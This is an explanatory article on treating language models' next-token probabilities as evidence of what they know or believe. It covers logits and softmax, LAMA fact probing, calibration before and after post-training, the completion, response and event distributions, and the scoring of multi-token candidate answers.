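# Reading a language model's beliefs from next-token probabilities

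## How an incomplete sentence becomes a probability

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. After "A whale is a kind of", it gives some probability to "mammal", some to "fish", some to "marine" (the likely start of "marine mammal"), and almost none to "Tuesday". Since the late 2010s, researchers have used these probabilities to study models. They write an incomplete sentence (the stem), choose possible answers to compare (the candidates), and take the candidates' probabilities as evidence of what the model knows, understands or believes. This measurement is called a logit readout, after the logits, the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities.

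Suppose a model is given an incomplete sentence about whales and assigns a probability of 0.6 to "mammal" as the next word and 0.1 to "fish". This may be because the model takes whales to be mammals. But it would also produce those numbers if the word "whale" raised the probability of "mammal" nearby, whatever the sentence asserted. Or perhaps people mostly write this phrase to correct someone who thinks whales are fish, in which case the 0.6 reflects a habit of writers as much as a fact about whales. Telling these cases apart is hard, and the first step is to understand how the probability is calculated from the incomplete sentence.

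### From text to logits

The model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Each token has an ID number, and the first layer of the model replaces each ID with a vector, a long list of numbers. Keeling and Street (2024) explain in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that tokens appearing in similar contexts get vectors that are close together. So the vectors for "whale" and "dolphin" are probably close together before the model processes the sentence.

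A stack of further layers then reworks the vectors. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, walk through this with the stem "New Orleans is in". In each layer a mechanism called attention first moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the vector for "in" can draw on those for "New", "Orleans" and "is". A small neural network then transforms each vector separately. The vector at a given layer and token position is a hidden state. Information runs only forwards, and the prediction uses exactly one hidden state, the one at the last layer for the last token. In the whale stem that token is "of". Whatever the model has about whales must reach the vector for "of", or it can't affect the answer. (Information can sit elsewhere in the network without getting there, which is why researchers also train small classifiers, or probes, on hidden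 states directly.)

Just before computing probabilities, the model multiplies its final hidden state by the output matrix, which many papers call the unembedding matrix. This matrix has a row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. To get the logit of "mammal", the model multiplies that token's row by the final hidden state, entry by entry, and adds up the products. If $h$ is the final hidden state and $W$ is the output matrix, the full list of logits is $Wh$. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes language models in general as a network that produces $h$ and a matrix that converts $h$ into logits.

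The hidden state $h$ is much smaller than the vocabulary. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo has a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens and a hidden state of roughly 4,600 numbers, though the second figure is an estimate from outside OpenAI. The model can't set the scores for all those tokens independently, because every score is a weighted sum of the same 4,600 or so numbers. A change to $h$ that raises the score for "mammal" will generally change the scores for many other tokens too.

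### From logits to probabilities

A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function converts the list of logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each one, which makes every score positive and keeps their order, and then dividing by the total so that the results add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, and then add 5 to every logit:

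| Token | Logit | $e^{\text{logit}}$ | Probability | Logit + 5 | $e^{\text{logit}+5}$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mammal | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 7 | 1,096.63 | 0.67 |
| fish | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 6 | 403.43 | 0.24 |
| plant | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 5 | 148.41 | 0.09 |
| Total | | 11.11 | 1.00 | | 1,648.47 | 1.00 |

Adding 5 to every logit multiplies every exponential by $e^5$, about 148. This factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. You therefore can't work out a token's probability from its logit of 7 without knowing the other logits. The difference between two logits does determine the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities, because $\ln(p_a/p_b) = x_a - x_b$. The logit for "mammal" is 1 higher than the logit for "fish", so "mammal" is $e$, or about 2.7, times as probable, whatever else is in the vocabulary.

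Unlike the ratio between two tokens' probabilities, a single token's probability depends on the logits of all the other tokens. Adding "marine" to the toy vocabulary with a logit of 2 lowers the probability of "mammal" from 0.67 to 0.40. The ratio of "mammal" to "fish" stays the same, and "marine" would probably have led to the same answer, as "marine mammal".

Training determines the probabilities but leaves the overall level of the logits free. The blog post *What does a language model model?* suggests that this level may still be informative. It discusses "spilled energy", a method for spotting made-up answers that Minut, Dewidar and Masi proposed in 2026, which relies on the size of the logits from one token to the next. The post's guess is that training happens to leave logits large in familiar contexts and small in bizarre ones, so their size partly tracks how ordinary the text is.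 This remains an open question, but it doesn't affect comparisons between candidates after a single stem, because any common shift in the logits cancels.

### Base and post-trained models

All models of this kind calculate next-token probabilities the same way, but what the probabilities reflect depends on the training. A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers feed it passages and adjust its parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. A post-trained model starts as a base model and is then trained further to follow instructions and give preferred answers. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe both stages in *Olmo 3*. The Allen Institute for AI and its partners trained base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, followed by smaller specialised stages. They then made an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version,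 which writes out its reasoning first. They trained both versions using supervised fine-tuning on example replies, tuning on contrasting pairs of replies, and reinforcement learning. The two stages overlap somewhat, because the base models' later training text deliberately included instruction data. Base models' next-token probabilities are typically calibrated, meaning that answers given a probability of 0.7 are right about 70% of the time. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically broke the calibration of models' answers. Chat models also tend to open with "Certainly" or "Sure", as *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes, so the first token's probabilities can reflect the choice of pleasantry instead of the answer.

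### Why not just sample an answer?

In ordinary use, people see the generated text but not the distribution. The software draws one token at random, weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. One draw from the toy distribution gives "mammal" two times in three, and it doesn't show whether "fish" had a probability of 0.24 or 0.00024. Estimates improve slowly with more draws. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) puts the smallest probability that $n$ random samples can measure at around $1/n$. Anything much rarer almost always has a count of zero, so a probability of one in ten billion looks the same as a far smaller one.

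The draws also depend on settings that the user picks. Temperature divides every logit by a number $T$ before the softmax. For the same model and stem, the toy probabilities become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at $T = 0.5$, and 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at $T = 2$. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose combined probability passes a threshold. At $T = 1$, a top-p threshold of 0.6 keeps only "mammal", so every draw gives "mammal". Keeling and Street make this objection to studies that count how often a model repeats an answer and treat the frequency as its confidence. They recommend a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and a top-p threshold of 1, which excludes nothing. These settings remove the distortion, but the draws then only converge on probabilities that one pass through the model had already produced.

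Reading the distribution requires access to it, which is trivial with open weights. Commercial services show less, but sometimes enough to work out a token's probability. Nazir and colleagues describe an OpenAI interface that reported the log-probability of the top token and let users add a bonus to any token's logit. If the top token is "mammal", a user can find the smallest bonus that makes "fish" overtake it. That bonus is the gap between their logits, and subtracting it from the log-probability of "mammal" gives the log-probability of "fish".

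### From fill-in-the-blank tests to LAMA

The method is older than language models. In 1953 Wilson L. Taylor described the cloze test, in which people fill in words missing from a passage. Psycholinguists adopted the test and use "cloze probability" for the share of people who complete a given context with a particular word. In 1983 Fischler and colleagues used sentences like "A robin is a bird" in a study, and Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, gave the same kind of sentence to BERT, a model that fills in a hidden word using the text on both sides of it. These sentences test hypernyms, words for a broader category, such as "bird" for "robin" or "mammal" for "whale". *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (2024) traces later tests of this kind, which switched the nouns from singular to plural and tried several prompts for the same relation.

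BERT was very good at predicting hypernyms, such as "bird" after "A robin is a", but it was insensitive to negation and preferred the same words after "A robin is not a". People showed a similar pattern in the 1983 study. The N400, an electrical brain response about 400 milliseconds into a word, is weaker for words that people expect, and after "not a" it was still weaker for "bird" than for an unrelated word.

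Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, turned the fill-in-the-blank test into a large-scale test of facts called LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis). They took facts made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, born in, Florence. For the encyclopedic facts, they wrote one template per relation by hand ("[S] was born in [O]"), filled in the subject, blanked out the object, and had each model rank about 21,000 tokens that all the models' vocabularies shared. They included only facts with a single-token answer. By their definition, a model "knows" a fact if it can predict the missing object.

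On the largest set, 34,039 facts from Wikidata, the larger version of BERT ranked the right token first 32.3% of the time, averaged over 41 relations, and in the top ten about 60% of the time. Always guessing the most common objects for each relation, regardless of the subject, would have scored 22.0%. BERT barely beat this baseline on relations that pair many subjects with many objects (24.3% against 22.0%), but far exceeded it on one-to-one relations such as "capital of" (74.5% against 1.8%).

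When an answer has several wordings, a model can split its probability between them. For "English bulldog is a subclass of", BERT's first choice was "dogs", with a probability of about 0.74. The expected answer, "dog", had about 0.09, so a score that counts only the top choice would mark the item wrong. A ranking also doesn't show how close two probabilities are. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, BERT gave Rome and the correct answer, Florence, nearly equal probabilities, but ranked Rome first.

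Researchers still use the technique, although BERT is long obsolete. Ettinger and colleagues guided the early development of Olmo 3 partly by the probability that small trial models gave to the correct answer, because such models often score no better than chance when they have to pick an answer.

### Three claims

People use a readout like 0.6 for "mammal" to support three quite different claims, and it's easy to slide from one to the next.

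The probability is the model's prediction, so by itself it establishes only that the model predicts this text. That result applies to this model, this stem and this token, and is not yet evidence of anything about whales.

A stronger claim is that the model has the information that whales are mammals. The LAMA definition of "knows" does not separate this from successful prediction, and Petroni and colleagues cautioned that BERT might not "understand" the sentences it had trained on. It could have learned which objects tend to occur alongside which subjects. The negation result shows why this kind of information may not be enough. A model that favours "bird" after both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a" has linked robins with birds without tracking what the sentence asserts. The model could also be guessing a frequent word. If "mammal" also ranks first after "A shark is a kind of", the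 whale result is very weak evidence that the model has this information. A low probability is also weak evidence that the information is missing. Petroni and colleagues found that other templates sometimes worked better than theirs, so they treated their scores as a lower bound on what the models knew.

Shanahan argued in 2022 that a system which only predicts sequences can't really know or believe anything, which would include believing that whales are mammals. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the trained system succeeds. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, and humans came to track the truth in some domains because doing so improves fitness. Their reply seems right, but it only shows that belief is possible. Keeling and Street raise the more specific problem that degrees of belief attach to propositions, while output probabilities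 attach to tokens. Getting from the probability of "mammal" to a degree of belief that whales are mammals requires a rule connecting the two. They consider several candidate rules for yes-or-no questions and find none that works.

Even with such a rule, a single number would not show how much new evidence would change a belief. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Answer, Different Future* that someone who has seen one head in two coin tosses and someone who has seen twenty in forty should both put the probability of another head at 0.5. After eight more heads, by the standard Bayesian formula, the first person's estimate should rise to 0.83 and the second's only to 0.58. The researchers gave models the same 64 tosses, either written out in order or summarized as counts, which are equivalent evidence for an ideal reasoner. They matched the two cases on the model's current estimate,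 then added the same sixteen new tosses to both. In five of the six models they ran locally, the estimates diverged, with one shifting 1.6 to 2.5 times as far as the other, though the format that produced the larger shift varied.

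## Deciding what the probability stands for

Even with a rule for mapping tokens to propositions, a readout of 0.6 for "mammal" could represent several things. It could be the share of writers who would continue the sentence that way, the chance that a model trained to answer well gives this reply, or the chance that whales are mammals. Wagner and Abend (2026) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that researchers often treat these quantities as interchangeable, and that this explains several supposed failures of language models.

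The completion distribution is how often each continuation would follow the stem in text like the training data. The response distribution is how likely a model trained to answer well is to give each reply. The event distribution is how likely each outcome is in the world. The three are hard to tell apart in an example about whales, because no whale is ever a fish, so Wagner and Abend use a biased coin.

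### One coin, three probabilities

Take a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The event probability of heads is 0.6, whatever anyone writes about it.

The completion probability depends on which outcomes people write about. If a hundred coin tosses give 60 heads and 40 tails, and people write about every heads but only half of the tails, the text contains 60 reports of heads and 20 of tails. A model that has learned this text perfectly gives "heads" a probability of 0.75 after "The coin landed on". These numbers are invented, but Wagner and Abend cite Gupta and colleagues (2025), who found that models generally favour heads even when the prompt describes the coin as fair.

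For the response probability, suppose a model has to guess the next toss and earns a point when it is right. If it answers "heads" with probability $q$, it is right this often:

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. Answering "heads" 60% of the time gives 52% accuracy, and answering "heads" every time gives 60%. A model trained for accuracy should therefore put all its probability on "heads", even if it knows the coin's exact bias. In this case, a probability of 1 doesn't mean that the model believes heads is certain.

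| Distribution | What it describes | Probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Reports in this text | 0.75 |
| Response | Guesses by a model trained for accuracy | 1 |
| Event | Tosses of the coin | 0.6 |

For the whale stem, the event probability is about 1. A settled fact involves no chance, so "event probability" here means how likely the statement is to be true given the evidence. A good answer to "What is a whale?" should also be "mammal" nearly every time. But writers continue "A whale is a kind of" in many ways, including "marine mammal" and "animal", so a base model could have all the relevant information about whales and still give "mammal" a probability of only 0.6.

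### When text matches the world

Wagner and Abend also work out when the completion and event distributions coincide. They imagine a speaker who has beliefs and some rule for turning them into words. If the stem makes clear that the speaker saw the coin land and always reports the result faithfully, then 60% of such reports mention heads, and a perfect model of this text gives "heads" 0.6. The speaker has to report every result, as well as report it faithfully. The writers who skipped half of the tails never wrote anything false, but their omissions raised the probability of "heads" to 0.75.

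A speaker who did not see the toss has to guess, and the text then reflects how people guess:

$$p(\text{heads} \mid \text{stem}) = \sum_f p(f \mid \text{stem}) \cdot p(f \text{ gives heads})$$

Each $f$ is a rule for turning a belief into a statement, and $p(f \mid \text{stem})$ is the share of speakers who use it. Suppose every speaker correctly believes that a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads. If 70% of them name the likelier side and the other 30% say "heads" with probability 0.6, the completion probability of "heads" is $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.88$. It would be 0.6 if everyone guessed the second way, but that is an odd way to guess, since it is right 52% of the time and always naming the likelier side is right 60% of the time.

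So a base model can learn the response distribution from its training text alone. It would learn the 0.88 without ever receiving a reward, because the people who wrote the text were trying to be right.

### Bananas and reporting bias

People rarely state what their readers already know. They mention a banana's colour mostly when it is green, not when it is yellow. The resulting gap between how common something is and how often text mentions it is called reporting bias. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) found that "green banana" is more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana" in Google's corpus of digitised books.

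One study asked online workers to rate how often 521 everyday objects come in each of eleven colours, and compared the ratings with text and with the language models of the time. In a corpus of books, a colour word came directly before about 6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and 20% of mentions of objects that come in any colour, such as cars. Picking the most frequent colour in the books gave the right answer for 44% of the single-colour objects. The best text-only model, RoBERTa, was right for 43%, and the models' colour distributions correlated more strongly with the text than with the human ratings.

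This problem mostly disappeared in larger models. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-3 and Google's PaLM on stems such as "It is known that most bananas have the color". After five worked examples, the largest versions ranked the right colour first for 82% and 81% of the single-colour objects. Wagner and Abend still use the banana as their example of reporting bias, but the example applies to models that were already out of date in 2022.

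The bias may still be in the completion distribution, though. One explanation that Liu and colleagues consider is that large models have learned how "most" affects what follows. People who write "most bananas are" go on to give the typical colour, so this stem appears in the rare texts where someone states the obvious. After "On the table lay a", the same model might well give "green banana" a higher probability than "yellow banana", which would accurately reflect what people write. Ranking the typical colour first is also easier than getting the whole distribution right. Across all 521 objects, the best rank correlation between a model's colours and the human ratings was 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement.

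### Disagreement about the shape of the Earth

Text can also mislead because its writers disagree. Wagner and Abend use rough figures from a 2022 survey of American adults, in which 80% said the Earth is round, 10% said it is flat and 10% were unsure. A model that matched this population perfectly would give a flat Earth a probability of 0.1, although the event probability is essentially zero. In about one conversation out of ten, it would also confidently say that the Earth is flat, without indicating that most people disagree. Wagner and Abend would prefer a single reply that reports the split in opinion and the scientific evidence. Training text is also not a representative survey, since some groups write far more than others.

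The share of text that supports a claim can also be lower than the probability that the claim is true. Suppose 101 people judge a question independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority is then right about 98% of the time, so an answer that gets 60% of the votes should be assigned a probability far above 0.6. This assumes that people make their mistakes independently, but believers in a flat Earth presumably share their sources. You therefore can't convert a share of the text into a probability of truth without knowing how the writers came to their opinions.

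### How training moves a model between the distributions

The training loss pulls a base model towards the completion distribution. Whenever the model gives probability $p$ to the token that actually came next, it incurs a loss of $-\ln p$. On text where 75% of the reports say heads, a model that gives "heads" probability $q$ has an average loss of

$$-0.75\ln q - 0.25\ln(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest, at 0.56, when $q = 0.75$. Raising $q$ to 0.99 roughly doubles it, to 1.16, because each report of tails then adds much more to the loss.

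Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss on different text, namely replies chosen to be helpful. If those replies state a best guess, the model learns to state a best guess. Reinforcement learning changes the objective itself. The reward applies to a single reply, so the average reward is highest when all the probability sits on the best one. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the earlier model, which stops the probability from going all the way to 1. In the textbook version of this set-up, the best possible model is

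$$q(y) \propto p(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $p$ is the earlier model's distribution, $r(y)$ is the average reward for reply $y$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. For the coin, "heads" starts at 0.75 and earns 0.6 on average, while "tails" starts at 0.25 and earns 0.4. With $\beta = 0.5$ the probability of "heads" becomes 0.82, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it becomes 0.96. Neither figure is the completion, response or event probability. A readout from a post-trained model can be a compromise between what people write and what earns reward, and it need not equal any quantity that a researcher wanted to measure.

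Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tracked the drift in real models. They told each model to choose between options with stated probabilities, such as 70% for A and 30% for B, and collected 200 replies. They measured the error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. A perfect match scores 0, and always answering A on the 70/30 task scores 0.3. OLMo 2's developers released the model from every stage of training. Its average error was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after tuning on contrasting pairs of replies, and 0.44 after reinforcement learning.

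Additional training doesn't always have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions more tokens, without instruction tuning, had an error of 0.17, compared with 0.20 for the base model and 0.54 for the instruction-tuned version. When Jang and colleagues added a fraction of the weight change from instruction tuning to a base model, larger fractions produced larger errors. Base models were not good at the task either, though. All three that the researchers compared failed on both of the uneven five-option distributions.

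These results don't fit the coin argument perfectly. Always guessing "heads" was the best way to be accurate, but these prompts asked for a random draw, so a model that always answers A fails to follow the instruction. Perhaps this happens because someone grading replies one at a time has no reason to mark A as wrong. But Jang and colleagues also found the effect in a Mistral model whose developers describe only supervised fine-tuning, so rewards from grading can't be the whole explanation.

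Developers can also reduce the mismatch with further training. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports fine-tuning 12 models on synthetic prompts that asked for draws from mathematical distributions. The models then matched stated probabilities much better, including for kinds of distribution that were not in the training set.

### Calibration before and after post-training

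Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by probability, take the gap between the average probability and the share of right answers in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting by bin size. If a bin holds 100 answers with an average probability of 0.9 and 70 are right, its gap is 0.2.

The best-known early result comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), which found that base models were well calibrated, while a model trained on human feedback looked very miscalibrated. Dividing the second model's logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on several tasks, so on those tasks the training had mostly just scaled up the logits. OpenAI's GPT-4 report described the same problem a year later, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI for the finding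 that post-training hurts calibration even when accuracy improves.

Some results after 2022 looked more encouraging. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5. The researchers suggested that calibration might improve with scale. But in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested 14 chat models on five sets of multiple-choice questions and found no correlation between a model's accuracy and its calibration error.

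In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six newer Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The average calibration error rose from 0.06 for the base models to 0.22 for the tuned models in chat format. Most of the rise came from the tuning itself, and the chat format added only about 0.03. Accuracy rose by about five percentage points. Reinforcement learning isn't necessary to produce this overconfidence, since *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that instruction tuning made models overconfident on MMLU regardless of the instruction dataset.

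Nobody trains base models to be calibrated, but Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that training should calibrate them anyway, because a miscalibrated model could easily be improved. If a model put 0.7 on its top answers and they were right only 60% of the time, lowering those probabilities would reduce its loss, and training should make such a simple correction. They prove part of this argument and conjecture the rest.

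Calibration is always measured against a set of questions and reference answers. On quizzes, the reference answers come from people who looked up the facts and reported them, and who are therefore close to Wagner and Abend's faithful speaker. Their analysis would thus predict that a base model is well calibrated on MMLU. Good calibration there gives little reason to trust the same model's probabilities after a stem about bananas on a table, because nobody writing such text was trying to report typical colours.

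Wagner and Abend regard much of the talk of poor calibration in post-trained models as a category error. A model meant to give its best guess every time will assign that guess a higher probability than its chance of being right. Ordinary scoring rules also push in this direction. Most benchmarks give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so a guess with a 30% chance of being right is worth 0.3 points more on average than admitting ignorance. This explains why overconfidence is so common, but it doesn't make the probabilities any safer to read as chances of being right.

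### Dice, cards and Shakespeare

Games of chance are a convenient test because everyone agrees on the event distribution. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek chat model ten short requests, such as flipping a coin, picking a playing card or picking a Shakespeare play. They told the models to reply only with the result, and collected five replies to each of two wordings, the second of which asked for a fair or random choice.

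Every reply was a possible outcome. No die came up seven, although DeepSeek sometimes left out a detail, such as the letter on a bingo ball. The probabilities were another matter. Both models answered "heads" and "4" every time, and the second wording produced these average probabilities for the chosen tokens:

| Request | Uniform probability | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
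| Six-sided die | 0.167 | 0.924 | 0.593 |
| Shakespeare play | 0.026 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Playing card | 0.019 | 0.13 | 0.994 |
| Bingo ball | 0.013 | 0.04 | 0.7 |
| Month and day | 0.003 | 0.028 | 0.6 |

GPT-4.1's probabilities are three times too high for the bingo ball and ten times too high for the date. Toney-Wails and Wails describe these results as nearly perfect because they differ from the uniform probability by only about 0.03. Asking for fairness didn't reliably help. It cut DeepSeek's probability for its chosen play from 0.98 to 0.4, but raised its probability for the die from 0.3 to 0.59. Five replies per wording is a small sample, and many of the answers take several tokens, which makes a single average hard to interpret. The coin and die answers don't have the problem of multiple tokens, and they show some of the largest errors.

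In follow-up conversations, both models could state the correct distributions, so a probability of 0.999 for "heads" is very poor evidence that GPT-4.1 believes the coin is loaded. Training for accuracy doesn't explain the number either. Every way of guessing a fair coin is right half the time, so such training would neither reward nor penalize always answering "heads".

Stating the odds in the prompt doesn't solve the problem. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024), by Lovering and colleagues, used word problems, such as one in which someone draws blindly from 17 red marbles and 99 blue ones. The probability of drawing red should be about 0.15, but according to Toney-Wails and Wails, the models' token probabilities did not match the numbers in such problems.

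### Should the model write the probability in its answer?

Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state the probability in its answer. If a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, a model rewarded for accuracy should answer "heads" when asked how the coin will land, but "60%" when asked for the chance of heads. The accurate answer to the second question is the event probability. Wagner and Abend concede that current models often state poor probabilities, but argue that better knowledge and reasoning would fix this, whereas fixing the token probabilities would require different training data or a different loss.

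The conference abstract of *Express Your Doubts* calls written probabilities "the only theoretically sound method", while the preprint's abstract calls them "a theoretically sound method" and its introduction makes an exception for a separately trained probability estimator. The weaker claim seems right, because the paper's argument shows that token probabilities can't be assumed to match event probabilities, not that they never do. Base models' token probabilities come close to matching on quizzes, and fine-tuning on known distributions improves the match elsewhere.

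Jang and colleagues provide the best evidence for asking a model to write out the distribution. GPT-4o answered A in all 200 draws on the 70/30 task, yet correctly wrote 0.70 and 0.30 when asked to describe the distribution. Across five tasks, the written descriptions had an average error of 0.03, against 0.43 or more for eight ways of asking for single draws. But the prompts stated the right numbers, so the model had to do little more than copy them. A harder test used 100 questions from Pew opinion surveys. GPT-4o's error was 0.22 when it estimated the spread of Americans' answers in one reply, and 0.46 when it answered as 100 different people and the researchers pooled the replies. The written estimates were clearly more accurate, though the task was to match public opinion rather than to judge what is true.

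Studies disagree about whether token probabilities or written confidence better indicate how likely a model's answer is to be right. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), by Tian and colleagues, reports that written confidence, combined with a temperature adjustment, was generally better calibrated than token probabilities for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2, often halving the calibration error. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the opposite in 2026. They showed each model a possible answer, asked whether it was correct, and measured the probability of the token "true". This probability was better calibrated than a written percentage in all six instruction-tuned models. For the larger Llama model in chat format, the calibration error was 0.11 for the token probability and 0.41 for the written percentage.

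Differences between the tests may explain part of this. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options of every question, so a model that wrote high percentages for everything did badly. They also used open models with at most 70 billion parameters. Still, a token probability did better than a written one in every tuned model they tried, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that only written probabilities are worth using.

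A written percentage is also a reply, which the model produces one token at a time after the answer it refers to, so that answer can affect it. In *Out of the Black Box*, Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026) had GPT-4o repeatedly label the same news items as (A) positive or (B) negative for a company's share price, and then write its confidence. For the same item, the confidence was on average 0.03 higher after an "A" than after a "B". Chen and colleagues treat this as a bias, but some of the difference could be reasonable, since a model that leans towards "positive" should be less confident when the sampled label is "negative".

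### Token probabilities as confidence scores

A badly calibrated probability can still be useful. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a model that puts 0.9 on every right answer and 0.8 on every wrong one. These probabilities don't match how often the model is right, but they separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. The usual measure of this separation is the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning probabilities at random gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

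Among the 14 chat models, the AUC ranged from 0.52 for Falcon 7B, whose answers were barely more accurate than guessing, to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo. More accurate models had clearly higher AUCs but were no better calibrated. Plaut and colleagues then let the models decline to answer when the probability fell below a threshold. When the scoring deducted points for wrong answers, a threshold set using just 20 questions with known answers improved the scores substantially.

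Chen and colleagues use the same idea in finance, under the name "inner probabilities". GPT-4o classified 100,000 news items about companies as good or bad for the share price, and they compared its answers with the day's price movement. The answers were right for 64.7% of items in the fifth with the most decisive token probabilities, and for about 51%, close to chance, in the least decisive fifth. They also simulated a strategy of buying shares after good overnight news and betting against them after bad news. Its Sharpe ratio, the return relative to its volatility, was 4.24 overall, 5.15 when they kept only high-confidence predictions, and around zero for the low-confidence ones. Sorting by the model's written confidence brought no such gain.

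These results count against the simplest reading of the coin argument. If post-training had moved the models all the way to the response distribution, every first choice would have a probability of 1, and the probabilities couldn't rank anything. In the formula for reinforcement learning with a penalty, a reply that is more likely to be right earns more reward on average, so its probability rises further. This inflates the probabilities but can keep them in roughly the right order.

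Chen and colleagues call the probabilities the model's beliefs, but they rely only on the order of the probabilities and rightly warn that the levels may be biased. AUC depends only on order, so an AUC of 0.86 would be the same whether the typical probability was 0.6 or 0.99. With enough known answers, a researcher can attach a success rate to each range of scores, as with the 64.7% for the most decisive fifth. But that figure comes from the price records and applies to similar news items, so it isn't a measure of GPT-4o's degree of belief.

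A score can also predict success without reflecting any weighing of evidence about the particular case. Familiar questions may get both more decisive probabilities and more right answers because the training text covered them well. Chen and colleagues have some evidence that a model's confidence also responds to evidence in the prompt. Telling GPT-4o that analysts agreed about a company, or about the meaning of a news item, raised its confidence, while adding loose words such as "clarity" and "conviction" had no effect. Yet when they asked it to recall past share returns with no other information, its confidence was also higher where its recall was correct. A decisive probability can therefore come from reading the news item or from memorising the outcome, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

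## Scoring the candidate answers

A language model outputs probabilities for tokens, but researchers usually want to compare answers. An answer can have several wordings, a wording can take several tokens, and two answers can start with the same token. To compare "mammal" with "fish", a researcher lists the possible wordings of each candidate answer, calculates the probability of every wording, and adds up the probabilities for each candidate. Dividing each sum by the total for all the candidates gives that candidate's share. The researcher should also report how much probability fell outside the list, because the shares don't show it.

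### From first tokens to answers

Suppose a model gives the following probabilities after "A whale is a kind of". All the numbers in this example are invented.

| First token | Probability | "mammal" comes next | "fish" comes next | Adds to mammal | Adds to fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fish | 0.20 | | | | 0.200 |
| marine | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.126 | 0.009 |
| mammal | 0.12 | | | 0.120 | |
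| large | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| Total | 0.60 | | | 0.276 | 0.229 |

On the first token alone, "fish" beats "mammal" by 0.20 to 0.12. But "marine" and "large" begin longer answers, so the researcher appends each one to the stem and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated given the text before it:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

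Here $x$ is the stem and $y_1$ to $y_n$ are the answer's tokens. "Marine mammal" gets 0.18 × 0.70 = 0.126, which is more than "mammal" gets on its own. Adding up the branches gives about 0.28 for mammal and 0.23 for fish, so the ranking reverses. The remaining 0.495 of the probability went to neither candidate. The two candidates' shares of their combined total are 0.55 and 0.45.

Part of the 0.20 for "fish" may belong to the other candidate, because "fish" could be the start of "fish-eating mammal", so the researcher should follow that branch too. The 0.12 for "mammal" already includes every continuation that starts with that word, such as "mammal that lives in the sea", so listing that phrase as another surface form would count its probability twice.

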